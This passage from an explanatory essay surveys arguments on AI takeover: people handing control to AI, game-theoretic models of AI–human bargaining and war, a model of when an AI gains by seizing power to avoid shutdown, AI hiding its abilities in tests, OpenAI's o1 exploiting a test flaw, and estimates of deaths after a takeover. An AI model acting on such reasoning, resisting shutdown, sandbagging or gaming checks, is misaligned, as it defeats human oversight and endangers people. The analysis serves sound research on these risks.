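People may give AI control willingly, rather than having it taken from them as the discussion so far has assumed. *Takeover Not Required*, an essay by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of ever more powerful AI, argues that they will put AI in charge of important systems because it works. In 2016, for example, Google used AI to cut the energy needed to cool its servers by 40%. Companies usually want the best AI they can afford, so the first system powerful enough to threaten everyone will probably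 already be running much of the economy.

A willing handover of control to an AI becomes a takeover if the AI later uses its position for its own goals and people can't get control back. By then, there might be no break-in to detect and no obvious moment to raise the alarm.

MIRI compares two investment firms with equally good AI to explain why caution might not last. The first employs a team to understand each trade before making it, while the second does whatever the AI recommends. If the AI is better than human traders, the second firm can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day and will earn much more money.

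Narayanan and Kapoor expect markets to favour caution, and the record of self-driving cars supports them. Waymo, known for being careful, leads the industry, while the more aggressive Cruise fell behind after regulators revoked its licence. But a car crash is easy to see and to trace to a company, whereas an AI with the wrong goals might earn profits for years before it did any visible harm. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast cars with social media, where it is hard to prove what caused a harm. They think social media companies have neglected safety and regulators have been slow to act. Competition is therefore more likely to reward caution when failures are early, visible and easy to trace.

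If people did become worried, they would have to agree to switch the AI off. MIRI recalls that when Thomas Edison died in 1931, the American government considered cutting off the whole country's electricity for two minutes as a tribute. Critics said this would cost tens of millions of dollars and put lives at risk, so President Hoover led a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights instead. Shutting down a dangerous AI might require rival countries to accept a much longer interruption, while experts still disagreed about whether there was any danger.

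The essay concedes that people would give up more to survive than to honour an inventor, but they would do so only if they believed in the threat. They also have more options than switching everything off at once. OpenAI could shut down one misbehaving deployment in July because few people depended on it. Removing AI would be much harder for a hospital that used to save a hundred patients a week and now saves two hundred with AI, because it would mean letting a hundred more people die every week to prevent a disaster that might never happen.

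## Would trading with people pay an AI better than conquest?

An AI that people could no longer switch off would still have to decide whether seizing control was worth the trouble. Matthew Barnett, of the AI start-up Mechanize, argues that it usually wouldn't be, even for an AI whose goals differ sharply from people's. A company could pay wages to an AI that cares only about paperclips, and the AI would spend them on paperclips. Both would gain without sharing any values, just as a restaurant gains by feeding strangers who pay.

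If Barnett is right, Carlsmith's fourth premise can fail even for an AI that wants a lot of power and money, because lawful work would be an easier way to get them.

### Barnett's case for compromise

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A misaligned AI wants resources for its own goals, and can get them lawfully if it can own property and sell its work.
2. A takeover attempt could fail or come to light too early, and each extra ally makes exposure more likely.
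3. Even a successful war destroys resources that the two sides could have divided.
4. Therefore, an AI that reasons well would usually do better to compromise.

On this view, a very capable AI has less need for violence than a weak one, because it can earn more. People would own much of the world's capital from the start, and Barnett expects them to retire comfortably on it and on government welfare.

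One worry is that AI systems would eventually agree among themselves to take the retirees' savings. Barnett replies that newer models will overtake each AI system in turn, so each has a reason to oppose a rule that lets the strong rob the obsolete. Societies rarely confiscate the wealth of 90-year-olds, who could do little to defend it. One critic answered that people treat farm animals terribly. Barnett thinks the comparison fails because animals can't make contracts and share no legal traditions with people.

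That is a fair reply about animals, but the comparison with pensioners has a weakness. Young people protect pensions partly because they expect to need them. AI systems can expect to become obsolete too, but they will never be human, so they could protect their own older models and leave people out. Barnett expects them to include people because they will inherit human culture and norms. This is partly a claim about what AI will value, and his argument was appealing largely because it seemed not to need one.

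Barnett thinks peace could fail. If transformative AI arrives this century, he puts the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at about 5%. That estimate doesn't cover futures in which people survive but lose control.

### Why a deal should beat a war

The political scientist James Fearon gave a well-known formal version of the third premise in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He asked why rational states ever fight, since both sides would be better off agreeing to the likely result and avoiding the losses of war.

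In his model, two sides dispute a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, the winner takes the whole pot, and both sides pay a cost whoever wins. Suppose an AI would beat people with probability 0.6, and that war would cost the AI 0.1 and people 0.2. Their expected results from fighting are:

- AI: 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5
- People: 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2

The AI prefers a deal to war if the deal gives it more than 0.5. People prefer a deal if it leaves them more than 0.2, which means giving the AI less than 0.8. Any split that gives the AI between 0.5 and 0.8 is therefore better than war for both. The width of this range, 0.3, is the total the two sides would lose by fighting, so an acceptable deal exists whenever fighting would leave them with less in total.

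Fearon needs three assumptions for this result: each side has some true probability of winning, neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake, and the sides can divide whatever they are disputing. He thinks they usually can divide it, because they can add money or concessions on other matters to the deal. They can also draw lots, as Mafia families have done to share out building contracts.

The model supports Barnett's claim that peace is possible, but it doesn't guarantee a peace that people would want. If the AI had a 99% chance of winning a war and would lose only 0.1% of the pot by fighting, it would accept no less than 98.9%, leaving people at most 1.1%. Such a deal would avoid bloodshed but could still disempower humanity permanently.

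In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to AI systems roughly as powerful as humanity. He leaves out much stronger systems because they would lose almost nothing in a fight, like a person stepping on an anthill. He thinks the usual causes of peace could be missing even between fairly equal sides.

### When the two sides disagree about the odds

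People and AI might fail to reach a deal because they disagree about who would win a war. Suppose people put the AI's chance of winning at 0.5, while the AI puts it at 0.9. The AI will demand at least 0.8, but people will offer at most 0.7. With these costs, no deal is possible if each side rates its own chances more than 0.3 higher than the other side does. If people overestimated the AI instead, they might concede too much, but they would avoid a war.

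Goldstein gives several reasons to expect disagreement. A score on a multiple-choice test doesn't convert into a chance of winning a war. The fighting might be largely digital, with few precedents, and AI systems often behave unpredictably in situations unlike their training. He also expects people to be overconfident. Someone who thinks AI could never be more than an obedient tool will put humanity's chance of winning close to 100% and see no reason to negotiate.

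Talking might not help, because each side gains from looking stronger than it is. A side can also lose an advantage by proving that it has one. Fearon writes that before its 1904 war with Russia, Japan could not convince the Russians that its forces were good. If Japan had explained how it planned to win, Russia could have prepared. An AI whose best weapon was an undiscovered software flaw would have the same difficulty, because people would fix the flaw as soon as they learned of it.

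An AI might also pretend to be weak. Mohseni analyses a case where people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, such systems are fairly rare, and an AI loses less by hiding its ability than it expects to gain by not being halted. Every highly capable system, including the well-meaning ones, would then hide its ability in tests. People couldn't learn from the tests how strong an AI is, and if they caught one hiding its strength, they couldn't infer that its goals are bad. A policy of stopping dangerous systems could therefore leave people without the information they need to bargain sensibly.

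These are reasons to expect mistakes, but they don't show that the mistakes will be large enough to cause a war. That depends on how much a war would destroy. If it would destroy 80% of the pot, the two sides could usually still reach a deal even if their estimates were badly wrong.

### Bargaining with a side that is getting stronger

War can break out even if both sides know the odds exactly. Suppose the AI's chance of winning is 0.6 now but will soon rise to 0.95, and that fighting would lose it 0.1 of what is at stake. Once its chance has risen, it will accept no less than 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85, which leaves people at most 0.15.

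Suppose also that the winner of a war keeps the pot for good, that the costs of war are permanent losses from each period's pot, and that all periods count equally. If there are *n* later periods, people can expect:

- from fighting now: 0.2 + 0.2*n*
- from a deal: at most 0.5 + 0.15*n*

A deal is better for people at first because they can get up to half of today's pot. But in each later period they get 0.05 less than if they had fought, and these losses outweigh the early gain of 0.3 once *n* is more than 6. With ten later periods, fighting gives people 2.2 and a deal gives them at most 2.0.

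Both sides would do better with a permanent agreement. If the AI took 0.6 in every period, for instance, it would get more than the 0.5 it expects from war, and people would get 0.4 instead of 0.2. But people can't rely on the AI to keep such an agreement, because it could demand new terms once it was stronger. Fearon points out that in cases like this, the weakening side attacks because it expects to have to accept a worse peace, not because it expects an invasion.

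The threshold of six periods depends on what the AI offers. Fearon lets the rising side give up the whole pot in the first period to delay a war, which makes waiting more attractive to the other side. But he also assumes that the rising side later demands as much as the other side will accept. By then, people would expect −0.15 from a war (0.05 − 0.2), so they would accept even a deal that gave them nothing.

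| People's share now | People's share in each later period | Fighting now is better for people if there are |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | more than 6 later periods |
| 1 | 0.15 | more than 16 later periods |
| 1 | 0 | more than 4 later periods |

People might start such a war just by trying to shut down every copy of the AI. The AI could foresee this and strike first. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) calculates when striking first would benefit the AI. In the model, an AI receives a fixed reward in every period it runs, and people shut it down with some probability in each period unless it takes over.

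Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of being shut down in each period and values each period's reward at 99% of the previous one's. If it cooperates, its expected future is worth about 50 periods of reward. If it takes over, it misses one period's reward but removes the threat of shutdown, so its future is worth 99 periods. Taking over is better for the AI unless it also loses more than about 49 periods' worth of reward in the process. An AI that valued each period's reward only half as much as the previous one's would cooperate, since its future would be worth about 2 periods of reward with cooperation and only 1 with a takeover.

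Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which removes the main risk in Barnett's second premise. If a failed attempt meant permanent shutdown, the patient AI would need at least a 51% chance of success for an attempt to be worthwhile, even if it had no other downside. Barnett's argument is much stronger for an AI with only a 10% chance.

People could also remove the AI's motive for a takeover by promising never to switch it off. In the model, cooperation would then be worth 100 periods of reward and a takeover 99. But people would have to give up one of their main protections, and the AI would have to believe the promise. Goldstein uses off switches as an example of something that is hard to divide in a bargain, because any agreement about who controls the switch also changes who would win the next dispute. An AI's right to improve itself raises the same problem.

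The speed at which power shifts also matters. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon finding that rational sides may keep adjusting a bargain if power shifts gradually, but have no time to do so if it jumps suddenly. He therefore recommends limiting how fast AI abilities grow, and in particular preventing AI from improving itself. Mohseni adds that a device to enforce the AI's promises would have to bind an AI that might later be smart enough to get around it. People are most likely to get a good enforcement device while the AI still needs them or has reason to fear them.

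### Keeping a war limited

If bargaining failed, the two sides might still agree to limit the fighting. Goldstein models this as a choice between limited and total war. Each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both hold back, and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do so.

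Human enemies often manage this with focal points, which are obvious stopping places that each side expects the other to recognise. The economist Thomas Schelling's examples include coastlines and the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Limits like these work best when both sides have something similar to lose. Armies may spare the enemy's cities to protect their own, but an AI might have no cities or civilians, and its data centres might be in human cities.

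Goldstein suggests giving AI its own territory, perhaps Antarctica, or publishing a list that matches each human city with a group of computers. The list would rely on an AI having valuable things to lose, even if they look nothing like a city. A lack of focal points makes a war more destructive once it has started, so it matters more to whether people would survive a takeover attempt than to whether an AI would make one.

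### A ruler that wants what people make

Barnett relies heavily on law, which needs someone to enforce it. In *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson asks what would happen without it. He grants that a superintelligence would be misaligned, hungry for resources and stronger than people. His example is an AI that wants zinc to make paperclips, and he gives people less and less protection in four cases:

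- **People can punish theft.** The AI would rather steal zinc than buy it, but it buys if it expects punishment. People will punish it only if doing so costs them less than the theft.
- **People can leave.** No government can punish the AI, but other superintelligences control nearby areas. An AI that took everything would drive people to a rival, so it takes only part of what they make.
- **People are trapped.** One AI rules everybody. It taxes people and leaves them enough to make it worth their while to keep producing zinc.
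- **The AI has one chance to take.** People make only what they need to live on, so there is little to steal. If the AI is patient enough, it pays them in advance to make more.

Thompson bases the last case on research into how traders dealt with bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule.

When people can't leave, how an AI treats them depends partly on its patience. Suppose it can take 10 units of zinc now and only 2 in each later period, because people stop making much, or it can tax them 6 units in every period. Taxing gets it 4 fewer units now but 4 more in each later period, which is better for the AI if it values each period more than half as much as the one before. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since people can back it up and it has no natural lifespan. He concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the AI nor leave, and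 the AI is short-sighted.

Thompson's model, in which an AI's patience seems to protect people, is compatible with Saklakov's, in which it seems to endanger them. A patient AI could seize power so that nobody could switch it off, and then tax people moderately because it wanted to keep getting their zinc for centuries. In the case where people are trapped, the takeover has already happened. So except where people can punish theft, Thompson's argument does more to show that people would survive a takeover than that an AI wouldn't attempt one.

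Even if people survived, their lives could be grim. Thompson accepts that his reasoning also applies to slavery, in which an AI would give its slaves food, medical care and education as long as this increased what it could extract from them. He argues that self-interest would at least discourage pointless cruelty.

People can count on being able to leave one AI for another only if several superintelligences compete for them without colluding, and each wants what people supply. Mohseni finds that competition between AI systems raises people's share, but never above the value of what people add to AI's output, so rival systems have no reason to bid for people if that value falls to nothing.

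All four cases assume that the AI wants what people produce. In his conclusion, Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI that doesn't. He thinks such an AI would have little reason to steal, though it might do harm by accident, such as by polluting. People could then pay it to stop. But if the AI needed nothing they made, it isn't clear what they would pay with.

In the zinc example, a strike also works only while the AI needs human miners. People can refuse to mine zinc, but the ore stays in the ground, so an AI with its own mines and machines could get it without them. People's land may then be the only thing they have that it wants.

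### Comparative advantage

Thompson replies that an AI could be better than people at mining and still prefer to leave it to them, because its computing power might be more valuable elsewhere, such as in designing spacecraft. This is an example of comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything.

Suppose an AI system and a person can each make zinc or electronic circuits:

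| | Zinc per day | Or circuits per day | Circuits given up for each tonne of zinc |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 10 tonnes | 100 | 10 |
| Person | 1 tonne | 1 | 1 |

The AI is ten times better than the person at making zinc and a hundred times better at making circuits. But the AI gives up ten circuits for each tonne of zinc it makes, while the person gives up only one. If they trade at five circuits a tonne, the person can spend the day making a tonne of zinc and trade it for five circuits, instead of making one circuit. The AI gets the tonne for five circuits instead of ten.

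Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts this reasoning in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. In his example, two countries trade hot dogs and buns, and both work fewer hours for the same meals. But he objects that the principle assumes the workers stay alive. Workers need food, land and energy, and the principle doesn't guarantee that their work is worth more than those things.

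Yudkowsky's main example is horses. Comparative advantage did not save them when cars arrived, because it isn't always profitable to give a horse enough hay to live on. Mohseni reports that the United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Yudkowsky also points to Europeans in the Americas, who could have traded peacefully with the people living there but often gained more by taking their land.

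The zinc example can include this objection. Suppose the person lives on a plot of land, and the AI could use the land and its sunlight to run machines instead. The person's tonne of zinc is worth ten circuits a day to the AI, since that is what the AI would give up to make it. If taking the land is free, the best choice depends on what the machines would produce there:

| What the plot would earn the AI without the person | What serves the AI best |
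|---|---|
| 3 circuits a day | Trading at 5 circuits a tonne, which gains it 5 a day |
| 7 circuits a day | Trading, but only if the price falls below 3 circuits a tonne |
| 30 circuits a day | Taking the land |

In the last row, the AI would take the land even if the person worked for nothing, because the zinc would be worth only ten circuits a day. The middle row leaves out forced labour, which would gain the AI more than paying the person if enforcing it took few resources. Comparative advantage holds in every row, because the person is always relatively better at making zinc, but it doesn't determine whether the person keeps the land.

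The economics writer Noah Smith has made the best-known case that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything. Mohseni explains Smith's reasoning that the amount of AI is limited, so AI would concentrate on the work where it had the greatest advantage. But Smith allows an exception. If energy can be turned into more computing power, starving people to make more AI could be profitable. This is the case in the last row of the table, on a larger scale.

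Copying can also push wages down without anyone taking land. If it costs two circuits a day to run an extra machine that makes a tonne of zinc, nobody will pay a person more than two circuits for the same work. The person in the example could still live on that, but someone whose food cost three circuits a day could not.

Unlike horses, people can own property, sue, vote and strike. They own the land and the power stations, so a law-abiding AI would have to buy or rent them. That could make landowners very rich, which is the comfortable retirement Barnett has in mind. But people who owned no land or other capital might face higher rents and food prices just as their wages fell, and could end up destitute through lawful trade alone.

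Enforced property rights also change the AI's calculation. If the AI expected a penalty worth more than 25 circuits a day for taking the land in the last row, it would do better to keep trading at five circuits a tonne. People would keep their land because of the penalty, since their work alone would not be worth enough to stop the AI from taking it.

### How much leverage people would need

Mohseni combines the value of people's work with their power to punish in a single condition. Suppose an AI doesn't care about people at all. It will accept a deal that leaves them better off than they were before AI only if:

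share of resources people need < 1 − *θ* + *γ*

Here *θ* is the fraction of the AI's full output that it could produce without people, so 1 − *θ* is what it gains from their cooperation. *γ* is the damage people could do if bargaining failed, also as a fraction of the AI's full output. The condition applies when people need a larger share to be as well off as before than they need to keep working.

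In the earlier example from Mohseni's model, people need a quarter of all resources to live as well as before. An AI that could produce 60% of its output alone gains the other 40% from people's cooperation, so it still comes out ahead after leaving them a quarter. If it could produce 80% alone, it would gain only 20%, so it would come out ahead only if leaving them a quarter also prevented them from doing damage worth more than 5% of its output. For a fully independent AI, that damage would have to be worth more than 25%.

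Economic growth affects both sides of the condition. If the AI's output grows tenfold and people can do no more damage than before, a threat worth 25% of its output shrinks to 2.5%. But if technology also makes resources ten times more productive when people use them, the share people need falls from 25% to 2.5% as well. Mohseni doubts this can continue indefinitely, because people will always need some minimum of land, food and energy, while an AI with an open-ended goal can always use more.

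Barnett's argument therefore works best when an AI still needs people or has good reason to fear them, and when power shifts slowly enough for both sides to renegotiate. Such an AI has a lot to lose by fighting. His critics are right about an AI that runs its own industry, could win with few losses and always has a use for more land and energy. Cotra and Lee disagree about how soon an AI could run its own industry, so they would also disagree about how long trade could protect people.

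Barnett argues that an AI with no need for people also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that people would lose nothing if the AI could get everything it wanted without touching what they have. But an AI could take resources from people without attacking them, by outbidding them for land and energy.

Some writers hope that law would protect people once they had lost their leverage. The legal scholar Peter Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to own property and make contracts, so that both sides would expect to gain from further trade. As Mohseni notes, they exclude the most capable systems, which "may simply not need anything from humans". A court can protect people from such a system only if something can enforce the court's rulings. If the enforcer is another AI, people depend on how much that AI cares about them. If it is a restriction built into the system,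 developers must have aligned the system at least enough for the restriction to hold.

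## Would people survive a takeover?

If no court could restrain an AI and no strike could hurt it, people's survival would depend on what the AI could do to them and what it wanted. It might be unable to kill everyone, because people are numerous and live almost everywhere. Or it might be able to kill everyone but choose not to, because it cared about people a little. Both possibilities concern future systems, since the 2026 International AI Safety Report, according to Axios, judged that existing AI could not make humanity lose control.

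An AI that still needed workers would have a selfish reason to keep them alive. An AI that profited from what people made would have the same reason, as in the model in *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*. Survival is hardest to argue for if the AI needs nothing from people.

### Whether an AI could kill everyone

In 2025 the research organisation RAND published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team hypothesised that people are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed for anyone to describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

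The team examined nuclear war, disease and climate change. They concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads. They considered disease a plausible extinction threat, although a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The main obstacle to killing everyone with disease would be communities that isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles, but the team could not rule out extinction from deliberate warming on a much larger scale.

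Vermeer's overall conclusion is that it would be very hard for an AI to kill everyone, but not impossible. By the team's reckoning, an AI would fail unless it had all of the following:

- the goal of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people, since it would still have to find the last survivors after society collapsed

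The last requirement is self-sufficiency, so the dispute between Cotra and Lee matters here too. Someone who shares Lee's view that self-sufficient AI is probably decades away has a reason to think deliberate extinction is also decades away. Vermeer thinks developers could create an AI that meets all four requirements, perhaps unintentionally. He still opposes halting AI development, because people care a great deal about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain.

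The Existential Risk Observatory objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that the RAND study gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods, and that researchers cannot predict the plans of something much cleverer than they are. One reader replied that even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools, and that critics should describe a method RAND had missed.

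The Observatory's other objection is stronger, because it doesn't require an unknown weapon. Conquerors rarely need to kill everyone to take control. The Netherlands had 9 million people in 1940 and surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 of them, or about 0.01%. An AI that gained control in a similar way could kill the rest later, by any means and over any length of time.

Most of the obstacles RAND describes apply to an AI attacking a world that people still run. Isolated communities would be much less safe from an AI that could search for them openly for a century. The study is therefore good evidence that exterminating humanity would be a difficult way to seize power, but weak evidence about what would happen after a takeover. Some of RAND's later work is about losing control. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux describes modelling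 how AI could gradually erode people's ability to make their own choices.

### Death as a side effect

Vermeer says that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident. But Yudkowsky and Soares, the co-founder and the president of MIRI, expect extinction to happen without any AI aiming for it. The main claim of their 2025 book, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), is that people will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build. In the book's central story, as I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review* recounts it, the AI keeps building power plants and factories until the Earth is too hot for people, though not for machines, with no final coordinated attack. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that building superhuman AI any time soon, with anything like modern methods, "would be a death sentence".

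In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares considers an AI that is completely indifferent to people. Such an AI could use the energy stored in living things. If it surrounded the Sun with machines to collect its light, the Earth would freeze. Asteroids and other stars wouldn't protect people, because the AI could use those as well.

Soares adds that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. Killing them might be easier than watching them forever. One commenter disagrees, arguing that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person, and that this would take few resources compared with feeding the people.

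Some horses survived the arrival of cars because people like having them around. Soares accepts that an AI that felt this way about people would spare them. His argument therefore also depends on the premise that AI will not care about people in this way, which he says his post does not try to establish.

MIRI's *The problem* (2025) supports that premise by claiming that most goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for people, and that most states of the world it might try to produce would be incompatible with human life. This argument also relies on counting possible goals, so Thorstad's objection to the power-seeking theorems, that developers do not pick goals at random, applies to it too.

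### The price of sparing people

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied to Soares that the important question is how much an AI would gain by killing people. He guessed the gain at between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people collectively spend far more than that on causes such as protecting the environment or respecting other people's gods. An AI with even a very slight preference for human survival might therefore give up that gain and let people live.

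In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt explains what an AI would give up by keeping people alive. An AI that wanted as many resources as possible would expand its industry on Earth and then spread to other galaxies. It could wreck the Earth's environment and still keep people alive in shelters, but Greenblatt expects that moving them there would delay it, probably by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. Because the universe is expanding, any delay would put some distant galaxies permanently out of reach, but he thinks the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually have.

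Greenblatt gives three reasons why a slight preference might still not be enough:

- **Impatience.** An AI that valued each year 1% less than the one before would lose about 0.08% of the value of its whole future by waiting a month. That is more than 800,000 times as much as a billionth.
- **Competition.** If several AI systems were racing to expand, one that paused to protect people might lose a large share of its resources to the others.
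- **Neglect.** People and organisations almost never get round to their very smallest priorities, and an AI might not either.

He notes that an impatient AI would also be less likely to attempt a takeover.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AI took over, there would be about a 25% chance of human extinction, and about 50% of people would die on average across the possible outcomes. He counts it as extinction if the takeover causes every human to die within 300 years. He also counts some other fates as deaths, such as an AI rewiring people's brains without their consent.

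He considers three causes of death, beginning with industrial expansion. He thinks there is an 85% chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a slight motive isn't enough. The chance that the motive exists and is enough is:

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

He also thinks there is perhaps a 30% chance that the AI is willing to spend more than a thousandth of its resources on people. That much spending would overcome most of the problems above, so he lowers the 20% to 15%, which raises the result to about 72%. Some AI systems might not want to expand quickly, which improves people's chances a little more. That leaves about a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

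Second, an AI might want people dead, or want to change them so drastically that it would amount to killing them. Training data contains a lot about people, so an AI could acquire strange preferences about them. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely and puts the chance that it would cause many deaths at 8%.

The takeover itself could be violent. An AI might kill people to improve its chances of winning or keeping power, and failed attempts by other systems could also kill many people. This danger is greater if the AI is fairly weak, because it would be less able to win without killing people.

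| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | A further 10% chance that a large share of people die |
| A wish to kill or transform people | 4% | A further 4% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people die in expectation, if expansion has not caused extinction |

The chances of extinction add up to 24%, or roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die from all three causes combined. Total expected deaths are therefore:

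0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

Greenblatt calls these "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic. The result depends heavily on the 85%, which covers both an AI's own kindness and the possibility that something else with power, such as an alien civilisation, would reward the AI for keeping people alive. In a later exchange, he guessed that such trades account for about 60% of his confidence and the AI's own preferences for 40%.

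A reader who followed the same reasoning put the chance that the AI would care even slightly about people at no more than 10% to 15%, with only about 1% coming from preferences it acquired in training. Replacing 85% with 15% lowers the first result from 68% to 12%, which makes industrial expansion very likely to kill most people. The calculation helps identify where people disagree, but it can't show who is right.

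Greenblatt doesn't think the answer should make much difference to what people do about AI, because even a takeover that everyone survived would probably make the future much worse.

### Half of humanity or nearly all of it

One respondent to Greenblatt gave a much higher estimate, that a takeover would kill about 89% of people in expectation. The respondent expects either few deaths or almost total extermination, and doubts that an AI would kill around half of humanity. The argument is that people would fight back once they realised that an AI's industry was about to make the planet uninhabitable, and would either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them.

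The writer argues that defences often hold for a while and then collapse. In an epidemic, for example, hospitals keep deaths low until they have too many patients to treat, and then deaths rise sharply. Airliner accidents follow a similar pattern. Most kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill an intermediate share.

The writer gives a 29% chance that an AI kills everyone or leaves only a tiny captive population, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These figures are for the future as a whole, including futures with no takeover. The reply doesn't show how they lead to 89%, but the number fits if takeovers make up only the first two groups, and half of people die on average in the second:

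(0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5) / (0.29 + 0.08) ≈ 0.89

On this reading, the calculation leaves out takeovers that kill almost nobody. If a tenth of the 63% were of that kind, expected deaths after a takeover would fall to about 76%. So the reply gives a good reason to doubt that only half of humanity would die, but much weaker support for the claim that nearly everyone would.

Greenblatt thinks low-death takeovers are realistic partly because human coups usually kill a small fraction of the population. Critics answer that a coup leader wants a country to govern, whereas an AI may have no use for people to govern. But Greenblatt mentions other reasons an AI might avoid mass killing. It might need human allies for a time, and early killings could provoke a stronger response before it was secure.

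### Sunlight for Earth

In an essay about the Sun on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky replies to people who say that a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone because the Solar System is so big. He thinks they put too much faith in how little an AI would have to give up by sparing the Earth. The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's output, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to leave a gap of that size to keep the Earth lit.

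The businessman Bernard Arnault has a fortune of $170 billion, and the same fraction of it is about $77. Yudkowsky says that Arnault would refuse to hand over $77 just because somebody asked. He would still be rich, but he would have slightly less to spend on what he wanted. Even if he gave away his whole fortune in random gifts of $77, he could fund only about 2.2 billion of them, and there are many more possible gifts than that.

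Yudkowsky accepts that Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie "if he wanted to", but argues that wanting the cookie would explain the purchase much better than his $170 billion fortune would. The size of the Solar System likewise gives an AI no reason to spare the Earth unless it already wants to.

Yudkowsky's argument is a good answer to anyone who relies only on the size of the Solar System. It does not answer Christiano or Greenblatt, who say that an AI would spare people if it cared slightly about them. One of Yudkowsky's own figures supports their view that sparing people would take few resources. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need around 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. But he thinks that developers who could make an AI care about people would not need the Solar System to be large.

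Yudkowsky also has to assume that at least one superintelligence would want nearly all the sunlight. An AI that wanted only a few gigawatts would leave plenty for people. He replies that companies want AI that works relentlessly on hard problems, so if one developer built an easygoing system, it or a competitor would build a more ambitious one. His example is OpenAI's o1 model. In one hacking test, the target program had failed to start, and the model found another flaw in the test, started the program itself and got the answer. That is evidence of persistence, but a system can work hard on a task and still stop once the task is done.

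### Would training leave any concern for people?

Much of the disagreement is about whether a misaligned AI would care about people at all. In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares argues that human kindness depends on many details of how human minds work. He argues that evolution did not aim at kindness directly, and that a very different mind would probably develop something people would not recognise as kindness. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 5* similarly says that AI is unlikely to care about people "even a small amount".

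Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. Humans are the only example of highly intelligent minds, and he thinks they would spend well over a millionth of their resources on the interests of weaker creatures. If many separate features of human life contributed to this kindness, other minds might become kind through features of their own. Soares and Yudkowsky would need to show that human circumstances were unusually good at producing kindness, and Christiano does not think they have. He could accept a 50% probability that an AI would care a little, but not one as low as 10%.

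Current AI also differs from a random mind because it learns from human writing and from rewards for kind behaviour. In the discussion under *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?*, a 2024 LessWrong post that called the dispute "unresolved", one contributor argued that people should consider the systems companies are likely to build first rather than all possible minds. On that view, slight kindness becomes considerably more likely, even if full alignment does not.

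Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a supplement to their book, that an AI that acts kindly 95% of the time may not be 95% kind. Like the agent that ignored the coin, it might have learned preferences that match what developers want during training but not afterward.

That possibility doesn't justify much confidence that an AI would be left with no concern for people. Soares himself told Christiano he thought an AI was moderately likely to care a tiny bit about something resembling people. But he expected it to replace people with a version it liked better, which he counted as killing them.

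### Would slight concern be enough?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI's other preferences could distort whatever concern it had for humans. People who want to preserve nature might still remove mosquitoes that kill children, or parasites that cause agony. Similarly, an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might edit people to its liking.

Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that an AI could interpret "free people getting what they want" in many ways. They give three examples, which they don't intend as predictions. The AI might grant every wish, including somebody's wish for humanity's destruction. It might enforce the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Or it might count worms as people and build a paradise for them because there are so many of them.

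Christiano thinks ordinary concern for others is less fragile than this. A considerate helper will try something else if the people being helped object strongly, and an AI would not need a complete theory of human welfare to discover that people don't want to die. This argument is persuasive about killing, since almost everyone would object and the AI would know it, but less so about gradual changes. People might welcome each change and still end up with a result they would have rejected at the start. Soares said the exchange had moved him somewhat towards thinking that a misaligned AI would alter people instead of killing them.

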